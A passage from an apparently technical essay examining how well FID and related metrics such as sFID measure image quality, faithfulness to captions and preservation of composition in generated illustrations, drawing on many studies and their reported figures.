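The experiment covered one generator, one subject and one drawing culture, and nobody knows whether the MoCo v2 extractor would work as well on European picture books. It also tested only visual quality. The generator started from random numbers, without a sentence or an original picture, so there was no meaning or composition to preserve. A correlation of 0.916 would show only that a better extractor improves FID as a measure of how well made a drawing looks.

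### Extractors trained on paintings and sketches

Evidence for paintings comes from a comparison of different programs. In *ArtFID*, Wright and Ommer (2022) retrained the Inception network on 241,088 artworks to recognise 595 artists and 109 styles. Their score multiplies two terms. The first grows with the Fréchet distance between the stylised images and the style images, computed with the retrained network. The second grows with the average difference between each stylised image and its original.

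Wright and Ommer applied the score to 13 style-transfer methods and asked online workers to choose between the methods' outputs in 31,200 tasks. The rank correlation between the score and the workers' preferences was 0.934. When they switched back to the ordinary ImageNet features and changed nothing else, the correlation fell to 0.302, which could easily be chance with 13 methods. The training images made a far bigger difference here than they did, on average, for the drawn hands. This may be because Wright and Ommer's network learned to tell artists and styles apart, and style is much of what separates one style-transfer method from another.

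Researchers who work on sketches have also replaced the extractor. *Creative Sketch Generation* (2020) describes an Inception model trained on QuickDraw, a collection of quick doodles in 345 classes, and *DoodleFormer* (2021) uses a model trained on the same collection. The first model classified 76.42% of test sketches correctly, so it learned something about line drawings, but recognising what a sketch shows is a different skill from judging how well it is drawn.

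Even an extractor trained on the right kind of image can miss some changes because of the task it was trained for. In *F?D*, Kabra and Balakrishnan blurred parts of face photographs and measured the Fréchet distance with six extractors, three of them trained on faces. Of those three, the one trained to tell whether two photographs show the same person responded to blurred eyes, noses or mouths, but the other two hardly did. A network trained partly to classify gender was unusually sensitive to hair length. CLIP responded to every change they tried, and they recommend it or similar networks over any trained on ImageNet. Sawada and Katsurai didn't include CLIP, so how well it would rank drawn hands is unknown.

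Since no single extractor is reliable, some researchers combine several. For each extractor, *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* measures how far the generated images are from a reference set of real images, and divides this by the distance for real images kept out of that set. It then averages the ratios across extractors. Doing the same for illustrations would need enough drawings to keep some out of the reference set, which is hard with a single illustrator. Barzilay and colleagues, for example, found 470 drawings by Korky Paul in 18 books.

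### What illustration papers do in practice

Barzilay and colleagues decided against using FID in 2021, writing that neither it nor the Inception Score had been proved effective for illustrations. They judged their results by eye and suggested human scoring for future work. This was reasonable because nobody had yet published a test like Sawada and Katsurai's.

Most later papers have not followed them. *NijiGAN* (2024), on turning photographs into anime scenes, uses FID as its main measure and adds average ratings from human judges. *GANime* (2025), on colouring anime and manga sketches, reports standard FID from samples of only 100 images, so few that sampling error alone can be very large. For anime video, *AniMatrix* (2026) replaces the video counterpart of FID with human ratings of five qualities, on the grounds that the metric penalises the exaggeration typical of anime.

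A paper that keeps Inception-v3 can also report how real art scores under the same conditions. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) reports an FID of 43.84 between 5,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 5,000 human artworks in the same ten styles. The FID between two random halves of the human artworks was 24.16, so part of the 43.84 doesn't reflect any fault in the generated images. That part is probably smaller than 24.16, because the halves were smaller than the full sets and small sets inflate FID. With 5,000 artworks on each side, the baseline would probably be nearer 12, and the generated images would compare less well with real art.

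## Can FID tell whether a picture keeps the meaning of its sentence?

Even the best feature extractor can't help FID with the match between a drawing and its sentence, because the calculation uses only the images.

### Reassigning the same pictures to different sentences

Suppose a generator illustrates two sentences, "A dog chases a cat" and "A cat chases a dog". It draws a dog running after a cat for the first and a cat running after a dog for the second. If we swap the pictures, both illustrations are wrong, but the set of generated pictures is unchanged.

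If a feature has a value of 0.30 in one picture and 0.50 in the other, its mean is (0.30 + 0.50)/2 = 0.40 before the swap and (0.50 + 0.30)/2 = 0.40 after it. The variances and covariances are also averages over the images, so they don't depend on the order of the images either. The mean m₂ and the covariance S₂ therefore stay the same, and two wrong illustrations get the same FID as two correct ones.

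FID does not depend on which picture goes with which sentence, however large the set. A thousand pictures can be paired with a thousand sentences in 1,000 × 999 × … × 1 ways, a number with 2,568 digits, and FID is the same for all of them, whether every picture suits its sentence or none does.

KID, precision and recall do not measure whether a picture keeps the meaning of its sentence either, since they also compare two unordered sets of images. Replacing Inception-v3 with another feature extractor, even CLIP, does not help, because the extractor still receives only the images and not their captions.

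FID compares the distribution of the pictures alone (the marginal distribution), not the distribution of sentence-picture pairs (the joint distribution). DeVries, Romero and colleagues (2019), in *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs*, give a simplified example in which a single number stands for each sentence and another for each picture. The covariances they chose imply a correlation between sentence and picture of about 0.71 in one set and 0.98 in the other, so the pictures follow the sentences much more closely in the second set. But the pictures have a mean of 0 and a variance of 2 in both sets, so the Fréchet distance between the two sets of pictures is zero.

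### Swapped captions and a badly chosen generator

DeVries and colleagues also tried this with real captions from CUB-200, a collection of 11,788 bird photographs with ten captions each. The collection lists many yes-or-no attributes for every bird, such as whether it has a curved bill or blue wings. The researchers gave photographs the captions of other photographs and measured the mismatch by counting the attributes on which the two birds differed.

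One example from DeVries and colleagues is a photograph of a summer tanager, a bird that is red almost all over. A caption 13 attributes away still fits fairly well: "A red bird with a short bill with a black cheek patch." At 39 attributes the caption describes a small brown bird with a yellow beak, and at 51 an ivory bird with a red crown. As the average mismatch grew, FID stayed constant, while a measure they had designed to include the captions rose.

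The flat line was certain in advance because both sets contained the same photographs, so the experiment illustrates the argument more than it tests it.

Their experiment with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is more informative because it compares models that FID could rank wrongly. They trained a GAN to draw whichever digit a user requests, and varied how much weight the training gave to producing the right digit. The version with the lowest FID, 56.87, drew the requested digit only 12.22% of the time, close to the roughly 10% expected from guessing. Another version had a slightly worse FID of 62.39 and was right 74.90% of the time. The most accurate version was right 98.01% of the time, but its FID was 115.23.

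FID was partly right here. The most accurate version drew worse and less varied digits, and the version with the lowest FID drew good ones. But a developer who chose by FID alone would have picked a generator whose output barely depended on the request. The researchers trained only one GAN per setting, so the exact figures could change in a second run.

### When obeying the sentence makes FID worse

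FID can also get worse because a generator does what the user wants. Suppose that a fifth of the faces in a reference set wear glasses, and that one feature is 1 for a face with glasses and 0 for a face without. Its mean is 0.2 and its standard deviation is 0.4. If every sentence describes a face with glasses, a generator that always includes them produces a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0, which adds 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80 to FID. A generator that ignores this detail and puts glasses on a random fifth of its faces adds nothing.

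Du, Yeh and colleagues rejected FID as an evaluation measure for this reason in *Text-Free Learning of a Natural Language Interface for Pretrained Face Generators* (2022). Their reference set would have been FFHQ, which contains 70,000 face photographs without captions. They had each method generate 25 faces for each of 400 descriptions, and those descriptions could not cover everyone in FFHQ. In an appendix, they show FID scores beside sample faces and point out that methods that ignored the text scored well.

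Their other measurements indicate that some methods made little use of the text. The researchers mixed each generated face with 99 random photographs and had CLIP pick the best match for the description. CLIP picked the generated face 79.5% of the time for their own method, but only 14.8% of the time for one mode of another program, StyleCLIP. They also scored how much the 25 faces generated for one description differed from each other. StyleCLIP's faces scored 0.930, close to the 0.961 for faces generated with no description at all.

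CLIP isn't a neutral measure in this comparison, because Du and colleagues built their method around it. But their objection to FID follows from the mismatch between the descriptions and the reference set, so it doesn't depend on CLIP. A reference set of an illustrator's published drawings can cause the same problem if the drawings rarely show what the sentences describe.

### When the reference pictures belong to the same sentences

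A defender of FID can reply that a careful researcher would choose a better reference set. For example, a researcher can generate one picture for each caption in COCO, a set of captioned photographs, and compare the results with those photographs. If the generator repeatedly makes the same mistake, the statistics of its pictures will differ from those of the photographs, and FID can increase.

FID can miss mismatches between pictures and their sentences. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 sentences mention a cat as their second object and the other 500 mention only one object, which isn't a cat. Suppose also that one of the features FID compares is 1 if the picture contains a cat and 0 if it doesn't, so its mean and standard deviation in the reference set are both 0.5. If a generator always leaves out the second object, it gets 500 pictures wrong, and both values fall to 0, which adds 0.25 + 0.25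 = 0.5 to FID. If it instead draws cats only for the 500 sentences that don't mention one, it gets all 1,000 pictures wrong, but the feature adds nothing to FID because its mean and standard deviation are still 0.5.

Segalis, Valevski and colleagues (2023) provide evidence for the reply in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words*. They suspected that image generators misunderstand sentences partly because the captions in their training data are poor. These captions usually come from the text that web pages attach to images, which may give a photographer's name and omit what the picture shows. The researchers tuned a captioning program on 100 images that people had described, each with one short and one long caption. They used it to write new captions for 10 million pictures and trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 further on the result. As a control, they trained another copy on the same pictures with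 the original web captions.

The table gives their results on COCO. Object accuracy is the percentage of requested objects that an automatic detector found. The counting error is lower when the number of objects in the picture is closer to the number in the caption. The position score is higher when relations such as "under" and "in front of" are correct more often.

| Further training | FID | Object accuracy | Counting error | Position score |
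|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.87 | 78.90 | 1.44 | 57.60 |
| Web captions | 17.53 | 78.99 | 1.47 | 57.40 |
| New short captions | 14.85 | 79.81 | 1.43 | 60.00 |
| New long captions | 15.61 | 84.59 | 1.32 | 63.27 |
| Short and long mixed | 14.84 | 84.34 | 1.32 | 62.42 |

With the mixed captions, FID and every measure of meaning improved together. Human raters agreed: they accepted 48.1% of the pictures for COCO captions, up from 29.3% for the original model. (They judged a version with four times as much further training as the one in the table, and rejected pictures with major deformities as well as those that didn't follow the caption.)

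The rows for short and long captions show why FID isn't a dependable guide to that improvement. Short captions brought almost all of the gain in FID but hardly improved object accuracy or counting. Long captions improved all three measures of meaning the most, yet had a worse FID than short ones. Segalis and colleagues explain that their short captions resembled COCO's own, which made the test more like the training. A developer using FID to choose between the two would have picked the generator that omitted more of the requested objects.

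Longer captions made FID worse in the COCO experiment, but had the opposite effect in a similar experiment on ImageNet. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large collection of training images, reports that the most verbose captions in the ImageNet experiment gave a low FID but hurt performance on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. A mixture of captions from four captioning programs gave better agreement between text and image. In both experiments, the captions that gave better FID scores were not the best for meaning.

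### Removing word order from the sentence

A more direct test of the reply is to damage the sentence before it reaches the generator. A text encoder turns the sentence into numbers for the image generator, and each word's numbers normally depend on the rest of the sentence. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) replaced those numbers with averages over many unrelated sentences that contained the same word. One version kept information about the word's position, while another removed it, so the generator couldn't distinguish "a white box on a black box" from "a black box on a white box". A third version also broke long words into fragments.

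The researchers generated pictures for 30,000 COCO captions. They had Gemma-3, a model that takes both images and text, compare each picture with one made from the undamaged caption and choose the better match. The table shows the results for the generator FLUX.2 Klein. Gemma-3 found no clear difference in the remaining comparisons.

| What the generator received | FID | Undamaged caption gave the better match | Damaged caption gave the better match |
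|---|---|---|---|
| Full caption | 27.2 | – | – |
| Words with their positions | 27.2 | 33.5% | 8.9% |
| Words without positions | 26.8 | 43.2% | 11.6% |
| Word fragments without positions | 26.9 | 57.0% | 11.7% |

The pictures matched their captions less and less often, while FID barely changed and was slightly better for the two worst versions. Some of the errors also don't cancel out. On GenEval, a separate test with short prompts, FLUX.2 drew both of two requested objects 92.7% of the time from the full prompt, but 58.9% of the time from words with their positions. That is close to the hypothetical generator that leaves out the second object, yet with the same damage, FID on COCO was 27.2. The COCO captions may have led to fewer omissions than GenEval's prompts, so this doesn't prove that FID missed an error of that size.

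The results for the other two generators were less clear. FLUX.1's FID rose from 25.6 to 27.6 when the words lost their positions. Stable Diffusion 3's FID stayed at 26.2 without positions and rose to 27.8 only with word fragments, although Gemma-3 preferred the pictures from full captions in both cases. So FID sometimes rises when meaning is lost, but an unchanged score is not reliable evidence that the meaning was kept. Spingarn and colleagues interpret FID as evidence about image quality.

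Lee and Pak's experiments also had a matching prompt for every reference image. They generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 15 to 50 denoising steps, and scored them with ImageReward, an automatic stand-in for the quality of individual pictures. ImageReward scores generally improved with more steps. FID also improved on two collections of face photographs, but it got worse on COCO, ImageNet and Flickr30K, another collection of captioned photographs. Lee and Pak found that FID followed the variety of the pictures more closely when the reference set was varied. Picture books cover many subjects, so FID may behave on them more as it does on COCO than on portraits, though nobody seems to have checked.

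### Finding the cause of a change in FID

Suppose a developer changes a generator but keeps the sentences, reference set and number of images the same, and FID rises by 3. Something about the pictures as a whole has changed. The generator may have stopped drawing cats, or it may have started drawing blurred cats or leaving the backgrounds empty. Lee and Kim found that, on COCO, clutter matters most to FID. A missing second object and a plain background both reduce clutter, but only the missing object is necessarily a failure of meaning.

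FID also does not identify which sentences were illustrated wrongly. A researcher can compute it separately for groups of sentences, such as those that mention a cat, and see which group scores worst. DeVries and colleagues describe a version of this for generators that draw a fixed list of classes. They note that FID is unreliable for small groups and that the method does not work when requests don't fall into classes. A storybook in which every sentence is different has few natural groups, and FID would still not detect pictures swapped within a group.

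FID sometimes ranks generators in the same order as measures of meaning do. Of three GANs that drew birds from captions, AttnGAN had both the best FID (13.6) and the closest match to the captions. DeVries and colleagues think such rankings mostly reflect image quality, because the generators they compared used their inputs in similar ways. A better generator may improve on both image quality and the handling of text, and FID will then appear to track meaning even though it doesn't measure it.

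### The kinds of meaning most at risk

A missing object changes what a set of pictures contains, but errors that show the right objects in the wrong way are harder to detect from the set's statistics. The clearest case is a picture that reverses who does what to whom, such as one of a cat chasing a dog when the sentence has the dog chasing the cat. Both animals are still present, and pooling removes most of the information about which one is in front.

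Generators often make this mistake. In *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Malakouti and Kovashka (2025) tested ten actions, including chasing, riding and feeding, in their usual and reversed directions. Asked for a mouse chasing a cat, the generators tended to draw the cat chasing the mouse, although they could draw a mouse chasing a boy. Malakouti and Kovashka conclude that the familiar scene interferes with drawing its rare reversal. This error is systematic, so the reply about matching reference sets applies in principle. But an ordinary reference set consists mostly of familiar scenes, so drawing the familiar one may improve FID.

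Attribute binding fails in a similar way. For "A red bench and a yellow clock", Segalis and colleagues found that the original Stable Diffusion either applied both colours to both objects or dropped one of them. If it made the bench yellow and the clock red, the picture would still contain the same two objects and colours. Inception-v3 might have a feature that responds specifically to yellow benches, but its training on object classes did not require one.

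Pooling also makes it hard to recover how many objects a picture contains. A feature that responds to dogs has a higher average when a picture has more dogs, but also when a single dog is larger, so three small dogs and one big one can give similar values. Counting errors can also cancel across a set of pictures, if the generator draws two dogs for some sentences that ask for three and three dogs for equally many that ask for two. Such errors are still common. In the GenEval results that Spingarn and colleagues report, FLUX.2 drew the right number of objects 83.5% of the time and Stable Diffusion 3 only 54.5%.

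Negation is a problem for FID because a forbidden object can look normal. Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026), in *NegT2IBench*, tested eleven generators on prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". Accuracy for colour fell from 85.0% to 31.3% when the prompt contained the negation. Across all the tests, the generators produced exactly what the prompt ruled out for 41.5% of the failed statements. The team scored the pictures with object detectors, which agreed with the majority of human annotators on 600 images about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

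A red cup drawn for "a non-red cup" is an ordinary picture of a cup, so it fits easily into a reference set with many red cups. The best generator also depended on the wording, with FLUX.2-dev leading on single positive statements and Janus-Pro-7B on single negated ones. Elfatairy and colleagues point out that one overall score would hide this difference.

An object named in a figurative sentence may not belong in the picture. Given "The boy ran like a cheetah", for example, a generator may add a real cheetah. *Simile Understanding in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes this kind of error and warns that general measures of image quality and text-image agreement may miss it. If the reference set contains many animals, a well-drawn cheetah won't necessarily raise FID.

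Mood depends even more on knowing the text. In *T2I-ReasonBench* (2025), human raters see a picture with an idiom and its meaning, and score the match from 1 to 5. A picture that shows the basic situation but misses details such as the tone gets a 3, a score raters could not give without the sentence. Hu and colleagues counted the polished landscape as a failure for Wang Changling's poem, but it would probably fit very well into a reference set of landscape paintings.

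## Can FID tell whether the composition of an original is kept?

When a program redraws the photograph of the mountain, a viewer can check whether the hut is still at the foot, on the left, and the same size. FID is poorly suited to this check for two reasons, and fixing one would not fix the other. Pooling removes most of the information about where things are in each picture, and the calculation never compares a picture with its own original.

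### How pooling hides a move

Just before its last pooling layer, Inception-v3 has an 8 × 8 grid of responses for each feature, with one response for each part of the picture. Pooling replaces these 64 responses with their average.

For example, suppose a feature that responds to huts has a response of 4 in the top left cell of a 2 × 2 grid and 0 in the other three. The average is (4 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1. If the hut moves to the bottom right, the average is still (0 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 1. A weak response of 1 in all four cells also gives 1, so the average doesn't show whether the response was concentrated in one cell.

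Resizing an object changes the average more than moving it does. In the 8 × 8 grid, a hut that fills one cell with a response of 6.4 adds 0.1 to the average. If the redrawn hut is twice as wide and tall, it fills four cells and adds 0.4. FID can therefore rise if a generator always draws huts too large.

The network keeps information about position until the pooling step. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, applied the final layer of five image classifiers to each grid cell separately instead of to the average. In more than 90% of ImageNet photographs, at least one cell over the object gave the right class. On a collection of photographs that classifiers usually get wrong, ResNet-50 classified 7.2% correctly using the average, but at least one grid cell gave the right class for 38.9%. Part of that gap arises because a grid offers many chances to be right.

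### What still gets through

Pooling does not remove all information about arrangement, because each response depends on a wide area of the picture, called its receptive field. The *receptive field* library, released with *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), gives a width of 1,311 pixels for Inception-v3. The pictures are only 299 pixels wide, so in principle every response can depend on the whole picture. In practice, Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that influence falls away from the centre of the field in a bell curve, with most of it concentrated in a fraction of the theoretical field. Each response therefore depends mostly on its own part of the picture and somewhat on the surroundings.

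A feature can therefore respond to an arrangement, such as a roof on top of a wall. If a generator draws the roof beside the wall, the response drops and so does the average. If it moves the whole hut across the valley, the roof is still on the wall and the average hardly changes. FID is thus more likely to rise when a generator breaks objects apart than when it moves them intact.

In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022) measured how much networks rely on the arrangement of an object's parts. They used one network to detect the parts and a second to name the object from them. When they shuffled the positions of the parts, accuracy fell sharply for sketches but only slightly for colour photographs of animals. Sketches lack textures such as fur, so the arrangement of their lines matters more. The networks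 learned arrangements only up to an intermediate scale, which suggests parts of an animal rather than the layout of a page. These networks had also been trained on sketches, unlike Inception-v3.

Even a thing's absolute position can survive pooling. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) shows that networks can be trained to identify which cell of a grid holds the content, using only the pooled features. This works because position is encoded across the features, some of which respond more in one place than in another. But that training required the networks to encode position, whereas Inception-v3 was trained to name objects wherever they appeared. *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?* (2020) reports 99.9% accuracy in telling left from right using a layer of AlexNet, an older network. That layer has separate connections for each position and doesn't average over them, so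 the result doesn't apply to FID.

### Swapping positions between pictures

Even if pooling lost no information, two errors of position could cancel out in FID, as they can when two illustrations are swapped between sentences. For example, a program might redraw two photographs, one with a hut on the left and one with a hut on the right, and move each hut to the other side. The set would still contain one picture of each kind, so FID would stay the same.

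DeVries and colleagues ran this experiment with 10,000 computer-made pictures, each of a simple textured shape on a black background. Each picture's label specified where the shape should be. For 30% of the pictures, they swapped labels between pairs that differed in only one respect: scale, orientation, horizontal position or vertical position. If the two shapes were at horizontal positions 4 and 7, each was then 3 pixels away from the position on its new label.

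FID stayed constant, as it did with the swapped bird captions. The researchers' own measure adds a numerical description of each label to the features of its picture. This measure rose in proportion to the error in position when the label was a box around the shape or an exact outline of it, but stayed as flat as FID when the label named only the kind of shape, such as a square or a heart. Adding a description of the original therefore helps only if that description includes the layout.

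That requirement is easy to miss when the original is a picture. DeVries and colleagues trained special networks to describe boxes and outlines because they suspected that Inception-v3 discards precise positions, yet they suggest using Inception-v3 itself to describe original pictures. Such descriptions would link each redrawn mountain to its photograph, but pooling would remove most of the information about the hut's position.

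They also compared existing programs that turn one picture into another, such as an outline of a shoe into a photograph of it. Pix2pix came closest to the true photographs on all four collections they tried, according to a measure that compares images pair by pair, but it had the worst FID on three of them. For shoes, its FID was 74.2, against 47.3 for BicycleGAN. This shows that FID can rank programs in nearly the opposite order to their closeness to particular pictures. It doesn't prove that BicycleGAN moved anything, because a shoe in the right place but the wrong colour also differs from the true photograph.

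### Spatial FID

*Generating Images with Sparse Representations* (Nash, Menick and colleagues, 2021) introduced spatial FID, or sFID, which skips pooling by using an earlier layer of Inception-v3 where the grid is 17 × 17. It takes seven features from that layer and keeps all 289 responses for each, which gives 7 × 17 × 17 = 2,023 numbers per picture. Nash, Menick and colleagues chose seven features to get about as many numbers as standard FID uses, not because those seven describe layout especially well. The rest of the calculation is the same as for FID.

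In the 2 × 2 example, a hut in the top left now gives the four numbers (4, 0, 0, 0) and a hut in the bottom right gives (0, 0, 0, 4). If every original has the hut in the top left and every redrawn version has it in the bottom right, the means differ by 4 in two places, so the distance is 4² + 4² = 32. Standard FID would give zero for this feature. sFID can therefore detect a generator that shifts objects in the same direction every time.

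This distance still compares sets of pictures, rather than each picture with its original. If half the originals have the hut in the top left and half in the bottom right, and the program moves every hut to the opposite corner, the originals and the generated pictures have the same mean, (2, 0, 0, 2), and the same covariance. The distance is zero even though every hut is in the wrong place. Nash and colleagues had no originals to preserve in their main comparison. They compared 50,000 generated pictures with an entire training set to see whether the typical layouts were similar.

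Their results confirm that sFID measures something different from FID. On photographs of faces, StyleGAN had a better FID than their own program (4.39 against 13.06), but their program had the better sFID (9.44 against 11.57). On photographs of churches, both scores ranked three programs in the same order.

But fine detail affects sFID as well as layout. Nash and colleagues also tested their program on enlarging small versions of ImageNet photographs. The small versions had the same layout as the full-sized photographs, but the loss of fine detail was enough to raise their sFID to 314.27, compared with 14.06 for the full-sized ones. The program's enlargements scored 11.06, so by this measure they were closer to the training photographs than other real photographs were. Fine detail also changes when a photograph becomes a pen drawing, so an illustrator's hatching could raise sFID even if the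 hut hasn't moved.

Researchers still use sFID as evidence about layout. *TerraDiT-Ω* (Wei, Sastry and colleagues, 2026) generates satellite images from maps of roads and buildings and reports sFID, among other metrics, as a measure of "spatial fidelity". Its table includes Stable Diffusion 3, which received only a text description, and InstanceDiffusion, which also received boxes marking where things should go. Stable Diffusion 3 had the better sFID on all three test sets, for example 14.21 against 22.60 on the first. InstanceDiffusion may have followed its boxes badly, because its makers designed it for ordinary photographs. But Stable Diffusion 3 had no map to follow, so its better score can't reflect closer agreement with each map.

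Another variant, single-image FID, compares one generated picture with one original but ignores position. *SinGAN* (2019) introduced it to evaluate a program that learns from one picture and produces variations on it. The score treats the locations in the grid as if they were separate images, and computes a mean and a covariance over them. In the 2 × 2 example, both pictures contain one response of 4 and three of 0, so the distance is zero wherever the hut stands. This suits *SinGAN*, whose variations are supposed to rearrange the scene. *FRPSS* (2026) still uses the score in this way, averaging it over 20 variations of each original. For a redrawn photograph, the score would mainly reflect the change in texture that the user wanted, and could miss an unwanted change in composition.

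### The originals or the artist's work as the reference set

A researcher who redraws photographs in an artist's style can compute the FID of the results against the photographs or against the artist's existing pictures. A useless program can get a perfect score on either comparison. If it returns every photograph unchanged, its FID against the photographs is zero, and any successful change of style would make that score worse. A program that ignores the photographs and returns scanned pages from Korky Paul's books has an FID of zero against those pages, even though the mountain and the hut are missing from its output.

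Papers on cartoonisation, which turns photographs into cartoon-like pictures, sometimes report both scores. In *Learning to Cartoonize Using White-box Cartoon Representations*, Wang and Yu (2020) compared their program with several others, including four versions of CartoonGAN, an earlier GAN for the same task. Each version imitates a different film or director. The table gives the results for landscapes.

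| Pictures | FID to cartoons | FID to photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged photographs | 162.89 | – |
| CartoonGAN, Shinkai version | 135.94 | 37.96 |
| CartoonGAN, Hosoda version | 130.76 | 58.13 |
| CartoonGAN, Hayao version | 127.35 | 86.48 |
| CartoonGAN, Paprika version | 127.05 | 118.56 |
| CycleGAN | 141.50 | 122.12 |
| Wang and Yu | 101.31 | 28.79 |

Across the four versions of CartoonGAN, the pictures get further from photographs as they get closer to cartoons. Wang and Yu's program has the best score in both columns, which neither of the two useless programs could achieve. Reporting both scores is therefore better than reporting one.

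Wang and Yu go further and take the low FID to photographs as a sign that their program "loyally preserves image content information". The score doesn't support that much. It shows that the results as a set still resemble photographs in their Inception features, as one would expect if the program kept the scenes, but also if it changed the photographs only a little. It also doesn't compare any result with its own photograph. If another program produced the same cartoons but mirrored each one, every composition would be reversed, but the FID to photographs would probably change very little, because landscapes have huts and trees on both sides. Researchers can test this on their own material by mirroring all the originals and computing FID between the two sets.

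In Wang and Yu's questionnaire, nobody had to judge whether a picture still showed the same scene in the same arrangement, so the claim about content rests on FID and the printed examples. Ten people rated 30 photographs, each processed by four programs, from 1 to 5 for resemblance to cartoons and for overall quality, which covered colour shifts, distorted textures and other artifacts. Wang and Yu's program scored clearly highest on both, with 4.017 for resemblance against 2.977 for CycleGAN, the runner-up.

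Later work adopted the same interpretation. In *Unsupervised Coherent Video Cartoonization with Perceptual Motion Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) present FID to cartoons as a measure of style and FID to photographs as a measure of "content consistency". Their program scores 87.96 on the first and 41.11 on the second. They credit the 41.11 to a component that moves the program's internal features back to their proper positions in the original. The component may well do that, and their enlarged examples show fewer deformed shapes. But they didn't report FID with and without the component, so we can't tell from the score how much it contributed.

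They also rescored Wang and Yu's program on different test pictures and got 90.98 and 50.69, whereas Wang and Yu had reported 101.31 and 28.79. So these "content" scores, like other FID scores, can't be compared between papers.

*Learning to Incorporate Texture Saliency Adaptive Attention to Image Cartoonization* (2022) reports FID only against real cartoons and interprets it as closeness of style. This use of the score is more defensible, but subject matter also affects FID. If the real cartoons are full of characters, a program could lower its FID by adding faces to the sky of a landscape.

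In one study of image editing, FID to the originals seems to have missed a change of composition. Trusca, Tuytelaars and Moens (2024), in *DM-Align*, studied programs that should carry out a written request, such as replacing a cat with a dog, and leave the rest of the picture alone. They measured similarity to the original pictures partly by FID. On one collection, a program called FlexIT came second of seven with an FID of 41.78, close behind their own program's 40.05. Yet they observe that FlexIT tends to distort pictures and zoom into them, and some of their examples come from this collection. Zooming changes the framing but leaves most of the objects in view, so it may hardly change the pooled features that FID compares. FlexIT came fifth by LPIPS, which compares each edited picture with its own original. Trusca and colleagues don't count how often FlexIT zoomed in, so other differences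 may explain some of the disagreement between the two measures.

### Separate scores for style and scene in children's books

Hicsonmez and colleagues avoided having to choose a reference set by training two classifiers, one for style and one for content. From their collection of 9,448 illustrations by 24 artists, they selected ten artists who draw full-page scenes, including Korky Paul, Axel Scheffler and Tony Ross. For each artist, they trained their own program, GANILLA, and three others to redraw photographs, then tested all four on 751 new photographs.

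The style classifier assigns a picture to one of the ten illustrators or to an eleventh class for photographs. It learned from random 100-by-100-pixel crops, which are too small to show much of a scene, so that it would have to rely on how the artist draws. The content classifier assigns a picture to one of ten types of outdoor scene, such as forest or street, or to a class for illustrations with no recognisable scene. It learned the scene types from photographs and the remaining class from drawings by the other 14 artists.

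They also collected 66 survey responses from 48 people. The table shows the average results. All figures are percentages except the last column, which gives the average rank for visual appeal from 1 (best) to 4.

| Program | Style, classifier | Scene, classifier | Style, people | Scene, people | Appeal, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartoonGAN | 60.6 | 23.2 | 40.9 | 67.0 | 2.68 |
| CycleGAN | 97.2 | 5.2 | 44.4 | 69.4 | 2.89 |
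| DualGAN | 46.5 | 57.5 | 54.5 | 68.1 | 2.18 |
| GANILLA | 84.5 | 20.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 2.21 |

According to the classifiers, CycleGAN imitated the illustrators almost perfectly but lost nearly every scene. Hicsonmez and colleagues averaged the two scores, which gives 51.2 for CycleGAN, 52.0 for DualGAN and 52.2 for GANILLA. These averages are nearly equal, although the three programs behaved very differently.

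They also removed the connections that carry edges and shapes from GANILLA's early layers to its later ones, and tested the result on five of the artists. The scene score fell from about 25% to below 1%, while the style score rose from about 92% to 96%. Anyone judging by style alone would therefore have chosen this version. It might well also have a better FID against the illustrators' pages, but Hicsonmez and colleagues did not compute FID.

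DualGAN leads on scenes mostly because it failed to transfer the style of five of the ten artists. For those five, it scored about 87% on scenes and less than 2% on style, so its outputs were close to the original photographs. For the other five, whose style it did pick up, its scene score averaged 28%. CartoonGAN also failed to transfer Korky Paul's style, scoring 89.6% on scenes and 0.7% on style. A high content score, like a low FID to the originals, can therefore mean that the photograph has hardly changed.

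People disagreed with the content classifier. They chose the right scene type for 67% to 70% of each program's pictures. If each response included one such answer per program, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the survey shows no difference between the four programs. People and the classifier disagreed most about CycleGAN, where people chose the right scene type for 69.4% of the pictures and the classifier did so for 5.2%.

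The design of the classifier probably explains much of this. It learned what a forest looks like from photographs and learned to put drawings in the remaining class, so it could put a convincing drawing of a forest there because it looked like a drawing. People have seen drawn forests before, and they may also recognise a forest from a few trees even when much of the picture is confused. Their answers would then overstate how well the scene was preserved.

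The style scores also conflict. The classifier scored CycleGAN far above DualGAN, but people rated CycleGAN lower. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, the stray faces in CycleGAN's pictures were pieces of the illustrators' own work, which raised its style score. A classifier trained on small crops can score such pieces highly wherever they appear, while a person also notices that a face is floating above a valley.

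Neither the survey questions nor the content classifier tested composition. The classifier checked only the type of scene, so it could classify a redrawn photograph as a mountain scene regardless of where the hut stood.

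## Does FID agree with people's judgements?

Because of its formula, FID cannot reliably match people's judgements of meaning or composition, but it could still agree with their judgements of visual quality. Several groups have checked this by computing FID for a number of generators and asking people about the pictures. Some asked about visual quality, some about fit to the text, and some only which picture people liked best.

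### Ranking different generators

In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) had four programs illustrate 1,000 captions from COCO. The programs were LAFITE, a GAN; GLIDE and Stable Diffusion 1.4, both diffusion models; and CogView2, which uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The researchers added the real photograph for each caption and had three online workers rate each picture, which gave 15,000 annotations. On scales from 1 to 5, the workers rated visual quality, judged by whether the picture looked like a real photo or an AI-generated one, and how well the picture matched the caption.

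| Pictures | Visual quality | Fit to the text | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 4.49 | 4.78 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 3.09 | 4.35 | 32.19 |
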